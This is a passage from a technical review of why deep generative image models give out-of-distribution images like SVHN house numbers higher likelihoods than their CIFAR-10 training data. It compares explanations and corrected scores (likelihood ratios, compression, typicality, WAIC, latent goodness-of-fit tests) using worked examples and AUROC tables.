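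The effect runs in only one direction. A flow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than SVHN images, as out-of-distribution detection requires. Several later experiments reproduced this asymmetry with other models. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) used Glow and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) used a flow and a diffusion model, and Bomatter and colleagues (2026) used a continuous flow. The table gives the AUROC of the raw likelihood.

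| Model | Trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN as OOD | Trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Glow (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | 8.8% | 98.3% |
| PixelCNN++ (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | 12.6% | 97.9% |
| Normalizing flow (Kamkari and colleagues) | 6.3% | 98.7% |
| Diffusion model (Kamkari and colleagues) | 6.4% | 99.6% |
| Continuous flow (Bomatter and colleagues) | 10.5% | 98.0% |

The diffusion model that Ding and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 pixels in 2025 had the same problem, so newer generative models have not removed it.

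These models still give some unfamiliar images low likelihoods. The original CIFAR-10 flow gave random noise 15.8 BPD, about twice what it takes to store the image uncompressed, but gave a uniform grey image only 0.59 BPD, far below any of the averages for photographs. Bomatter and colleagues similarly found that the images with the highest likelihoods were simple, with plain backgrounds.

### The volume term

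A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a latent-density term and a volume term, so Nalisnick and colleagues examined the two separately. The latent-density term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, which would have helped detection. But the volume term was higher for SVHN by a larger amount, so SVHN had the higher log-likelihood overall.

To test whether the volume term was the cause, they trained a version of Glow whose coupling layers shift values without scaling them. Its other layers mix the colour channels in the same way for every image, so the volume term is a constant and can't affect the ranking. SVHN still had the higher likelihood, which in this model can happen only if its images land closer to the centre of the latent Gaussian.

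An approximation suggests why they do. If P is the distribution of the training data, Q is the OOD distribution and both have the same mean, a second-order expansion around that mean gives

E_Q[log p(x)] − E_P[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[C(Σ_Q − Σ_P)].

Here Σ_P and Σ_Q are the covariance matrices, C contains the second derivatives of the model's log density at the mean, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Near a peak, the log density curves downward, so data with less variance get a higher average likelihood. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They also raised the likelihood of each data set by moving its pixel values toward mid-grey, which reduces the variance.

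The approximation predicts that the constant-volume model assigns SVHN a higher likelihood whatever the model's parameters. This prediction has limited scope because the expansion is accurate only near the mean and the calculation ignores correlations between pixels.

### The entropy identity

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give an exact formula that applies to any density model. Let q be the density of the OOD data and p_θ the density of the model. Adding and subtracting log q(x) gives

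E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = E_Q[log q(x)] − E_Q[log (q(x) / p_θ(x))] = −H(Q) − KL(Q ‖ p_θ).

The same steps work for the training distribution P. Subtracting one result from the other gives

E_P[log p_θ(x)] − E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − KL(P ‖ p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

With a perfect model, KL(P ‖ p_θ) is zero, and the right-hand side reduces to the formula used to help explain why the likelihood works better on tables than on images. A negative value means the OOD data score higher on average.

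For example, let P be N(0, I), a Gaussian with variance 1 in every dimension, and suppose the model is perfect. Let Q be N(0, 0.25 I), which has the same centre but half the standard deviation. For each dimension,

- KL(Q ‖ P) = ½(0.25 − 1 − log 0.25) = 0.318 nats,
- H(Q) − H(P) = ½ log 0.25 = −0.693 nats.

The sum is −0.375, so Q scores higher by 0.375 nats per dimension, or 1,152 nats over all 3,072 dimensions. The earlier approximation is exact here, since half the product of the curvature (−1) and the variance difference (−0.75) is 0.375.

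Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound how often a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, which the average difference alone doesn't determine. If the difference between their log-likelihoods (OOD minus ID) has mean μ > 0 and variance σ², Chebyshev's inequality implies that the OOD input scores higher with a probability of at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the example, μ is 1,152 and σ is about 40, so a perfect density model gives the OOD input the higher likelihood in at least 99.8% of pairs.

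Entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem leave measuring it to future work. The BPD figures from Nalisnick and colleagues still give a rough estimate, because a model's average BPD on a data set is the entropy of the data plus their divergence from the model, both in bits per dimension. A Glow model trained on SVHN averaged 2.06 BPD on SVHN test images, while the CIFAR-10 model averaged 2.39 on the same images. The divergence between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 model is therefore at least 0.33 BPD. If each model is close to perfect on its own data, the entropy of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN by about 1.4 BPD, roughly four times as much. Neither model is perfect, so these are only the likely sizes of the two terms.

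Experiments that alter the images support the same explanation. Bomatter and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Blurring the images or reducing their contrast gave AUROCs of 19% to 26%, so the altered images usually had higher likelihoods than the originals. Adding random noise gave an AUROC of about 100%. The pictures still showed the same animals and vehicles, so changed content can't explain these results. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* reports the reverse intervention, in which adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 flow from very low to nearly 100% once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01.

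However, these interventions don't isolate entropy. Noise raises the entropy of the images, but it also makes neighbouring pixels less alike, which may increase their divergence from the model. The results therefore also fit the view that the models mainly measure how well nearby pixels predict one another.

### High density without much probability

The CIFAR-10 model can rate house numbers as highly likely without ever generating them because the probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density. In the Gaussian example, the density of P is highest at the centre, where it is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than at a typical sample. But samples from P fall at a distance of about √3,072, or 55, from the centre, because there is far more volume at that distance than near the centre. Samples from Q fall at a distance of about 28. The density of P is much higher there than at its own typical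 samples, yet the probability that a sample from P lands that close to the centre is below e⁻⁹⁷⁷.

The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes that SVHN images lie in a high-density region outside the typical set of a model trained on CIFAR-10, as the samples from Q do in this example.

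Kamkari and colleagues attribute the small volume to the intrinsic dimension of the data, which they estimate around each input. Smooth, simple images should have a lower intrinsic dimension than detailed ones.

They illustrate the idea with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The ID component has standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller standard deviation ε in the third. The OOD component has standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and its weight in the mixture is a small number δ. The model's density at the OOD centre is about δσ/ε times its density at the ID centre. With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the OOD centre has ten times the density, although only one sample in a thousand comes from that component. Each further direction in which the OOD data are narrow and the ID data are wide multiplies the ratio by another σ/ε, or 10,000,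 so the OOD centre could have the higher density with an even smaller weight.

This account also explains the asymmetry. If a model gave high density to OOD data that vary in more directions than the training data, those data would take up a large share of its probability, and it would often generate such images. Kamkari and colleagues found that, in flows trained on clothing, digits had higher likelihoods but lower estimated intrinsic dimension than clothing, as their account predicts.

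### What the models learn about pixels

The geometric argument explains how simple images can receive a high density at little cost, but not why a model trained on animals and vehicles should give it to house numbers in particular. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, look for the reason in the coupling layers. For each pixel x that such a layer changes, the output is

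y = (x + t) exp(s),

where the shift t and the log scale s depend only on the unchanged pixels. Raising s increases the volume term, but it also magnifies x + t, which lowers the latent density unless x + t is small. The likelihood is therefore high when −t is an accurate prediction of the hidden pixel x. If the typical prediction error is 0.1, the layer can multiply it by 10 to reach a standard deviation of 1, which contributes log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the volume term. If the error is 0.01, the layer can multiply it by 100 and gain 4.6 nats. An image whose pixels are easier to predict thus gains 2.3 nats for every transformed pixel.

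In many flows, the hidden and visible pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern. The best guess for a hidden pixel is then usually the colour of its neighbours, whether the picture shows a shoe or a digit. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits accurately, and that the scale term s was especially large in backgrounds and other patches of uniform colour.

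They then hid half of the image at a time, so that neighbouring pixels gave little help. The first coupling layer of the clothing model predicted the bottom half poorly, but later layers reconstructed the hidden half of a digit almost perfectly. The model could not have learned to do this from what digits look like. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the first layer had instead encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the next layer could recover it. This process, which they call co-adaptation, works for many kinds of images, so it raises the likelihood of unfamiliar images too.

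Schirrmeister and colleagues attribute the result to low-level features common to all natural images. They trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection from the web. The likelihoods from any two models had a rank correlation above 0.96, so a model trained on house numbers ranked images in nearly the same order as one trained on animals and vehicles. A much simpler score, based only on how much each pixel differs from the average of its neighbours, had a rank correlation above 0.83 with the Glow likelihoods.

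Another experiment by Schirrmeister and colleagues separated texture from shape. A Fourier transform breaks an image into wave patterns, each with an amplitude, which measures its strength, and a phase, which determines its position. They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The mixture looked more like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the other image. The likelihood therefore depended far more on the strength of fine and coarse patterns than on the shapes a person would recognise.

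Changing the architecture can improve detection. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with fully connected ones, the AUROC for clothing against digits rose from 15% to 81%. The new model fit clothing much worse, at 4.8 BPD instead of 2.9. Kirichenko and colleagues improved detection by narrowing the networks inside the coupling layers, and also by training flows on features from a pretrained network instead of pixels.

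H(P) and H(Q) are properties of the data and are the same for both versions of Glow, so in the entropy identity these changes must come from the divergences. Switching to fully connected layers raised the divergence between clothing and the model by 1.9 BPD, which on its own makes detection worse. For detection to improve, the divergence between digits and the model must have risen by even more. Entropy and shared pixel features are therefore compatible explanations. Simple images have low entropy, so only a large divergence can prevent the wrong ranking, and convolutional models keep that divergence small because what they learn about pixels applies to almost any image.

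It is less clear how much the problem depends on these architectures. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) reports a weaker effect in two flexible kinds of flow built from fully connected networks, and attributes the problem mainly to optimisation. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that some energy-based models do give these outliers lower likelihoods, but reports experiments in which the same models' densities are inaccurate for OOD inputs. Ranking one pair of data sets correctly is therefore weak evidence that a model's density is accurate.

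### The case for estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead attribute the high likelihoods to estimation error, because they expect the true CIFAR-10 density to be zero for an image of a house number. Such errors can arise when a model is too simple for its data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) considers data from two narrow Gaussians centred at −1 and 1, each with a variance of 0.01. The best-fitting single Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1, so its density is highest at 0, where there are practically no data.

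The error can also be much harder to notice. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the ID data is uniform over a million images, and the OOD data is uniform over 10,000 others. Suppose a model gives 1% of its probability to the OOD images and the rest to the ID images, spread evenly within each group. Each OOD image then has a probability of one in a million, and each ID image has 0.99 in a million. Every OOD image ranks above every ID image, although the model's average log-likelihood on ID data is only 0.01 nats lower than it would be without the error. If there are only 100 OOD images, giving them 0.01% of the probability has the same effect on the ranking and lowers the average by only 0.0001 nats. A model can therefore generate good images and have an excellent average likelihood but still fail as a detector.

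Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a standard architecture could represent a model that ranks the images correctly. They trained PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST, and its likelihood detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of only 9.7%. When they added a term to the training loss that lowered the likelihood of digits, the AUROC rose to 100%, while the average log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that flows can separate two data sets when trained to do so. Both results show that the architectures can represent a model that fits the training data about as well and ranks the images correctly, but that ordinary training doesn't produce it. Neither result offers a general detector, because training used the OOD data.

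Kirichenko and colleagues explain that any model that generalises puts some probability outside the training images. Moving that probability from one unseen region to another doesn't change the training likelihood, so maximum likelihood gives little guidance about where to put it. The architecture and training procedure therefore determine where it goes.

### Kamkari and colleagues against estimation error

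Kamkari and colleagues agree that CIFAR-10 and SVHN images probably don't overlap, but they reject poor model fit as the explanation. They point to images generated by the models, which usually had lower likelihoods than both the OOD images and real ID images. A model is by definition a perfect density model of its own samples, so poor fit can't explain why the OOD images rank above them.

This is good evidence that a perfect density can fail as a detector on realistic image distributions, not only on Gaussians. It is weaker evidence about the true distribution of CIFAR-10, because the distribution of generated images may already contain the error that Zhang and colleagues describe.

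The same experiment also provides evidence of poor fit. If a model matched the training distribution, generated and real images would have the same distribution of likelihoods. The generated images have lower likelihoods, which suggests that the model is more spread out than the data. Zhang and colleagues note that maximum likelihood favours such solutions when data are limited. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that one mismatch in flows is in the latent values that encode fine detail. These values cluster tightly around zero for natural images, whether ID or OOD, but have a standard deviation of 1 in generated images by design.

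The two groups disagree less than they appear to. Kamkari and colleagues say that a good model can still be wrong in a region of very small volume, and Zhang and colleagues call this estimation error. Kamkari and colleagues add that the volume is small because simple images vary in fewer directions.

### Would a perfect model still fail?

The explanation depends on whether the true training distribution P can ever produce images like those from the OOD distribution Q. If it can't, KL(Q ‖ P) is infinite, and a perfect model would give every OOD image a density of zero. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede this and accept that poor model fit may be part of the problem, since real models give SVHN high likelihoods.

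| Explanation | Would the effect remain under a perfect model? |
|---|---|
| Low entropy, or data "inside" the training distribution (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem; Nalisnick and colleagues) | Yes, if the distributions overlap enough for the entropy difference to exceed the divergence |
| Local pixel correlations and shared features (Kirichenko and colleagues; Schirrmeister and colleagues) | Not as a bias of the architecture, because a perfect model has none |
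| Low intrinsic dimension (Kamkari and colleagues) | No, if ID and OOD images never overlap, as they assume |
| Estimation error (Zhang and colleagues) | No, by definition |

But a perfect model would fail even if the two distributions overlapped very slightly. Suppose that a fraction w of the images in the true CIFAR-10 distribution look exactly like draws from SVHN. An example might be a truck photographed so closely that only the number on its door is visible. The density p(x) is then at least w q(x), so KL(Q ‖ P) is at most log(1/w). A perfect model would still give house numbers the higher average likelihood if log(1/w) were less than H(P) − H(Q). The rough entropy difference of 1.4 BPD amounts to about 4,300 bits per image, so w would only have to exceed 2⁻⁴³⁰⁰, or about one image in 10¹³⁰⁰.

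No data set could distinguish a fraction that small from zero, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of no overlap is untestable. They are right that a perfect model would detect every house number if the assumption holds exactly, but if it fails by even one image in 10¹⁰⁰, the entropy argument applies and a perfect model would fail. Researchers can measure the low-level statistics of the two data sets, but those statistics don't show which case is true.

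The same calculation explains why better density models have helped so little. A model that wrongly gives a fraction w of its probability to house numbers loses only about w nats of average log-likelihood on CIFAR-10. When w is one in 10¹⁰⁰, removing the error has practically no effect on the training loss, even though the error is large enough to rank house numbers above CIFAR-10 images. The interventions that corrected the ranking changed the architecture, the training objective or the images themselves. Lower BPD on the training distribution therefore does not reliably indicate whether a model will detect simpler images, even if Zhang and colleagues are right about the cause.

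## Whether corrected likelihood scores work

Better density models have done little to stop simple images from receiving high likelihoods, so several groups have kept the model and changed the score. Each new score is based on an explanation of the failure. For example, if blank backgrounds inflate the likelihood, cancelling their contribution should restore the right ranking. But almost any penalty on simple images will separate house numbers from CIFAR-10, so success on that pair is only weak evidence for an explanation. A good correction also has to work when the OOD images are at least as complex as the training data.

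### Likelihood ratios against a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, started from the problem of identifying bacteria from DNA fragments, many of which come from uncatalogued bacteria. They trained an autoregressive model on 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood had an AUROC of only 62.6%. It depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which can be similar in unrelated bacteria.

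Their correction treats an input as a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, and assumes that the two are independent. It compares the main model p_θ with a background model p_0:

log [p_θ(x) / p_0(x)] = log [p_θ(x_B) / p_0(x_B)] + log [p_θ(x_S) / p_0(x_S)].

If both models fit the background equally well, the background term is zero and only the semantic term remains. Nobody has to label which letters or pixels belong to the background. A low ratio flags the input as possibly out-of-distribution.

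Ren and colleagues trained the background model, a second copy of the network, on corrupted data, usually with 10% to 20% of the letters or pixels replaced at random. The corruption should destroy the patterns specific to the training classes but preserve general statistics.

Suppose a clothing picture has 400 blank pixels and 384 others, and a handwritten digit has 650 blank pixels and 134 others. The clothing model gives each blank pixel a probability of 99%, which lowers the log-likelihood by 0.01 nats. Each other pixel lowers it by 3 nats in the clothing picture and 3.5 in the digit. The log-likelihoods are then −1,156 for the clothing and −476 for the digit, so the model wrongly scores the digit as more familiar. If the background model's log-likelihood also falls by 0.01 nats for each blank pixel, but by 3.5 for each other pixel in both pictures, the log ratio is 192 for the clothing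 and 0 for the digit, which correctly ranks the clothing as more familiar.

In practice, the cancellation is only approximate. A model trained with 10% noise should give a blank pixel a probability of about 90%, so each blank pixel adds about 0.1 nats to the log ratio. The two values become 230 and 62. Their order stays the same here, but it might not if the semantic difference were smaller.

The ratio raised the AUROC from 8.9% to 99.4% for detecting digits with a model trained on clothing images, and from 9.5% to 93.0% for detecting house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10. On bacterial DNA, its AUROC was 75.5%, compared with 69.5% for an ensemble of 20 classifiers, and the ratio was roughly independent of the share of G and C bases. These results are good evidence that background statistics distort the likelihood.

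Part of the gain comes from information about OOD data. Ren and colleagues used OOD examples from other sources, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, to choose the noise rate and a penalty on large weights. The background model also replaces p(x|OOD) in the density ratio that an ideal detector would use, so the method assumes that corrupted training data are a reasonable substitute for unfamiliar inputs.

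### Subtracting the length of a compressed file

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, blame the complexity of the whole image. When they made images of random noise simpler by averaging over larger and larger blocks of pixels, a CIFAR-10 model gave them steadily higher likelihoods. They then measured complexity as an image's size after lossless compression. Across twelve data sets, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood under CIFAR-10 models was between −0.90 and −0.96. Compressed size alone had an AUROC of 7.7% on house numbers, close to the 8.3% for Glow's likelihood.

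Their score subtracts the compressed length L(x) from the model's code length, both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −(1/D) log₂ p(x) − L(x).

A high score suggests that an input is out of distribution. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 5.0 in the compressed file, and an image of a house number takes 2.4 and 3.2. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives scores of −1.5 for the photograph and −0.8 for the house number, so the house number is more suspicious even though its likelihood is higher.

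S(x) is also a likelihood ratio. A lossless code that spends B bits on an image implicitly gives it a probability of 2^(−B), so S(x) compares the trained model with a general-purpose model of images. The trained model should have its largest advantage on inputs like the training data. Unlike Ren and colleagues' method, S(x) needs no second network or tuning, but it still assumes that a file format compresses OOD images well.

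The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, using a compressor called FLIF.

| OOD data | Glow, raw | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, raw | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 62.1% | 86.3% | 62.4% | 77.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
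| CIFAR-10 test images | 56.4% | 61.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% |

The last row should be 50% because those images are in-distribution. Serrà and colleagues took their in-distribution scores from training images, so Glow's 61.8% probably reflects partial memorisation of those images. Memorisation must also account for some of Glow's 73.6% on CIFAR-100. PixelCNN++ shows much less of this effect, and its corrected score on CIFAR-100 is close to chance. The compression correction helps when the data sets differ in complexity or low-level statistics, but does little to detect new classes of similar photographs.

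The choice of compressor also matters. With Glow, the AUROC on house numbers was 78.7% with PNG, 95.0% with FLIF and 97.4% with JPEG2000. For digits under a clothing model, it was 49.3% with JPEG2000 and 99.7% with FLIF. A user can choose a compressor without OOD data by picking the one that produces the smallest files, which was almost always FLIF.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the idea to diffusion models and reports that complexity strongly affects the parts of the likelihood bound that come from low noise levels.

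### Typicality

Typicality tests reject an input if its likelihood is unusually low or high. In the earlier example of two Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions, the squared length of an ID sample is a sum of 3,072 squared values, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so it averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of √6,144, or about 78. The OOD samples have half the standard deviation in every dimension, so their squared length averages 768 with a standard deviation of about 20.

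The log density is a constant minus half the squared length, so the OOD samples, which are shorter than usual, have higher density and a one-sided threshold accepts them all. A two-sided test rejects them because their squared length, 768, is 29 standard deviations below the usual value.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* turns this into a test for a batch of M inputs:

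ε̂ = | −(1/M) Σ_m log p(x_m) − H |.

Here H is the entropy of the model, which the paper estimates as the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. The paper sets the threshold for ε̂ by repeatedly drawing batches of ID inputs that the model did not train on. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, and it flagged 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

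Many detectors have to judge one input at a time, which is harder with real photographs than in the Gaussian example. There, the squared length has a standard deviation of 78, which corresponds to 39 nats of log-likelihood, or 0.018 bits per dimension. If the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images were as concentrated, the average gap of about 1.07 bits per dimension between them and house numbers would be 58 standard deviations, and one image would be enough to tell the two apart. The likelihoods of real photographs vary far more, since their pixels are strongly dependent and some photographs are much simpler than others. Bomatter and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 images that a single-input typicality test rated most suspicious were mostly simple pictures.

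Larger batches cannot help if the ID and OOD data have the same average likelihood. Under a flow trained on faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was even closer to that of the training faces than the average for held-out faces was. How close the averages are depends on the model as well as the data. With images of clothing as ID data and images of letters as OOD data, the test flagged 99% of OOD batches of two images under a variational autoencoder, but only 1% of OOD batches of 25 under PixelCNN.

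A single-input typicality test can also do worse than chance. When Bomatter and colleagues trained a flow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on faces, typicality had an AUROC of 42.1%, because the likelihoods of faces cluster more tightly around the CIFAR-10 average than the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images.

Even in the Gaussian example, the typicality test uses only the density. The vector (55.4, 0, 0, …, 0) has a squared length of about 3,072, so it passes the test, although practically no Gaussian sample has all its length in one coordinate.

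### Uncertainty about the density itself

If several density models fit the training data equally well, they might disagree about unfamiliar inputs, as classifiers in an ensemble do. Choi and colleagues use this idea in WAIC, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion:

WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p(x|θ)] − Var_θ[log p(x|θ)].

One corrected score is the mean log-likelihood minus its variance, both estimated across an ensemble of models, and a low score is suspicious. The variance is in squared units, so the ranking of images can depend on whether the log-likelihood is measured in nats or bits. Suppose image A has a mean of −7,000 nats and a variance of 100, and image B has a mean of −6,500 nats and a variance of 550. In nats, A scores −7,100 and B scores −7,050, so A is more suspicious. In bits, A scores about −10,310 and B about −10,520, so B is more suspicious.

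Choi and colleagues reported that WAIC reached an AUROC of 100% for house numbers under CIFAR-10 models. The typicality paper reports a failed attempt to replicate WAIC's published performance, and Ren and colleagues obtained only 22.1% for digits under clothing models. Bomatter and colleagues trained five continuous flows on CIFAR-10 and obtained 33.2% for house numbers, with largely overlapping variances for the two data sets. They suspect that their flows give more stable likelihoods than the Glow models in the original work. If so, the earlier signal came partly from unstable training, and better training would remove it.

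Averaging the members' likelihoods without the variance term is even less promising, since it barely changed the ranking of house numbers when Nalisnick and colleagues tried it. Averaging can't correct a mistake that every member makes. But the experiment doesn't rule out a score that uses only how much the members disagree.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use such a score. Their training procedure samples M plausible settings of the decoder's parameters instead of settling on one. For each input, they divide every model's likelihood by the sum over all models to get weights w_m, and compute

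D(x) = 1 / Σ_m w_m².

With M models, the score is M if they all give the input the same likelihood, and close to 1 if one gives it a much higher likelihood than the rest. A low score means the models disagree, which suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. With two models, the score is 2 if their likelihoods are equal, 1.65 if their log-likelihoods differ by 1 nat, and 1.01 if they differ by 5 nats. Multiplying all the likelihoods by the same factor doesn't change the score, so a high density shared by all the models, as with simple images, doesn't affect it.

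The best version of the score reached 92.1% for digits under models trained on clothing, compared with 55.7% for the likelihood. On clothing classes left out of training, the best result was 69.3%, compared with 56.5%. For CIFAR-10 images under models trained on house numbers, the score reached 81.4% and the likelihood 57.4%, but flows already detect these images well. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato did not report results for house numbers under a CIFAR-10 model, where flows fail, because their autoencoder's likelihood already worked fairly well there. The score clearly improves on the likelihood of a small autoencoder, but these experiments do not show whether it improves on the likelihood of stronger density models.

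### Corrections retested on the same flow

In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Donghwan Kim and Hyunsoo Yoon compared several corrections on ResFlow, a normalizing flow built from residual blocks. Bomatter and colleagues did the same with a continuous flow. Both groups used PNG for the complexity correction. The table gives AUROCs for single images, with the training data named first in each column.

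| Score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | House numbers, CIFAR-10 | Faces, house numbers | Faces, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResFlow, raw likelihood | 2.6% | 99.7% | 1.6% | 58.2% |
| ResFlow, background ratio | 85.1% | 96.4% | 44.6% | 18.3% |
| ResFlow, complexity | 79.4% | 99.1% | 80.0% | 57.4% |
| ResFlow, typicality | 88.7% | 99.4% | 94.9% | 60.8% |
| Continuous flow, raw likelihood | 10.5% | 98.0% | 17.9% | 72.8% |
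| Continuous flow, complexity | 78.2% | 72.9% | 7.7% | 22.4% |
| Continuous flow, typicality | 79.0% | 95.4% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| Continuous flow, WAIC | 33.2% | 74.5% | 44.9% | 60.9% |

Every correction improves the familiar failure in the first column, but most also worsen a result that was acceptable before. With flows trained on faces and tested on house numbers, the complexity correction scored 80.0% with one flow and 7.7% with the other. Both used the same compressor, so the difference probably comes from the flows. A user could not have predicted it from the result on CIFAR-10.

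Corrections can make detection much worse when the OOD images are more complex than the training data. When a ResFlow model trained on digits was tested on clothing, the raw likelihood scored 97.9%, the complexity correction 34.1% and the background ratio 8.7%. Low likelihood correctly marked the clothing as OOD, but subtracting complexity cancelled that signal. The background model's likelihood must have fallen even more from digits to clothing than the main model's did, so the two models did not score the background alike. Typicality still scored 96.9%, since it rejects both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods. It is the most reliable correction in the table, but it scored below 50% with both flows when CIFAR-10 was the training data and faces were the OOD data.

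### Noise scaled by similarity to the training data

Kim and Yoon's own method starts from the finding that noise raises the entropy of images and so lowers their likelihood. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average log-likelihood of ID data exceeds that of the noisy OOD data Q by at least

(d/2) log(e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ p_θ),

where d is the number of dimensions, and P is the ID distribution. The bound rises with σ. A detector cannot add noise to OOD images alone, because it doesn't know which they are, so the method adds more noise to images that look less like the training data.

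It measures likeness with a ResNet-152 encoder pretrained on ImageNet. It finds λ, the highest cosine similarity between the new image's features and those of any training image, and adds noise with standard deviation 0.4(1 − λ) to the new image's pixels. The score is the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image. A variant gives the flow only noise, with standard deviation 0.1(1 − λ), instead of the noisy image.

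| Score on ResFlow | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, faces | Clothing, digits | Faces, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 2.6% | 63.5% | 88.0% | 58.2% |
| Image plus scaled noise | 99.2% | 98.3% | 92.1% | 99.99% |
| Scaled noise only | 99.4% | 98.8% | 94.4% | 99.99% |
| Similarity λ, without the flow | 99.5% | 98.9% | 94.5% | 99.99% |

The noise-only variant works because the flow in effect measures the noise level. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 when λ = 0.9 and 0.04 when λ = 0.6. The noisier input has higher entropy by log 4, or 1.39 nats, per dimension, which is about 4,260 nats over the whole image, and the flow gives it a lower likelihood. Since the standard deviation depends only on λ, the ranking also depends only on λ, apart from chance variation.

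Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy affects the ranking more than content does. Their experiment is good evidence of this for flows, but it also means that the detection comes from the borrowed encoder. Similarity alone matched or beat the full method on nine of their ten pairs of data sets, and Kim and Yoon do not claim that the full method is better.

They argue that the flow would contribute more if similarity were a weaker signal. To test this, they drew λ at random from slightly different distributions for ID and OOD images, so that similarity alone scored about 76%. With house numbers as ID data, the full method then scored 78% to 82%, so the flow added something. However, the raw likelihood scores more than 99% on the same pairs, which means the added noise hid most of what the flow could detect by itself.

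The flow also contributed little in tests on corrupted digits. On digits with altered brightness, the full method scored 99.2% and similarity alone scored 98.3%. On digits of a different size, a change that largely preserves entropy, similarity alone did better, scoring 78.8% against the full method's 76.8%.

### Goodness-of-fit tests on the latent vector

A flow can provide evidence beyond the likelihood, because it maps every image to a latent vector that should look like Gaussian noise if the image is in-distribution. Older tests of the latent vector check only its length. With ResFlow, such a test scored 93.4% at detecting house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10, but 0.6% at detecting clothing with a model trained on digits.

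Bomatter and colleagues instead treat the 3,072 numbers in one latent vector as 3,072 draws from a standard Gaussian, which makes a statistical test possible for a single image. Their method, Signal in the Noise, computes two statistics:

- The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted numbers with the distribution expected of a standard Gaussian. It is high if their mean, variance or shape is wrong.
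- The other statistic checks whether the numbers are independent. It splits the vector into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by its mean. The expected value for independent Gaussian noise is 1, and repeating patterns raise it.

The method ranks each statistic against its values on ID images set aside for calibration, and uses the higher rank as the score. The vector (55.4, 0, 0, …, 0), which a typicality test accepts, would fail the Anderson–Darling test because all but one of its entries are zero.

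With the same continuous flow as in the earlier table, the AUROC on house numbers was 94.6% under the CIFAR-10 model and 98.6% under the model of faces. On CIFAR-10 images, it was 98.6% under the model of house numbers and 91.0% under the model of faces. Across 19 kinds of corruption applied to CIFAR-10, the AUROC averaged 85%, compared with 59% for the likelihood, 69% for typicality, and 78% for density of states estimation, which checks whether the likelihood and its two components have usual values.

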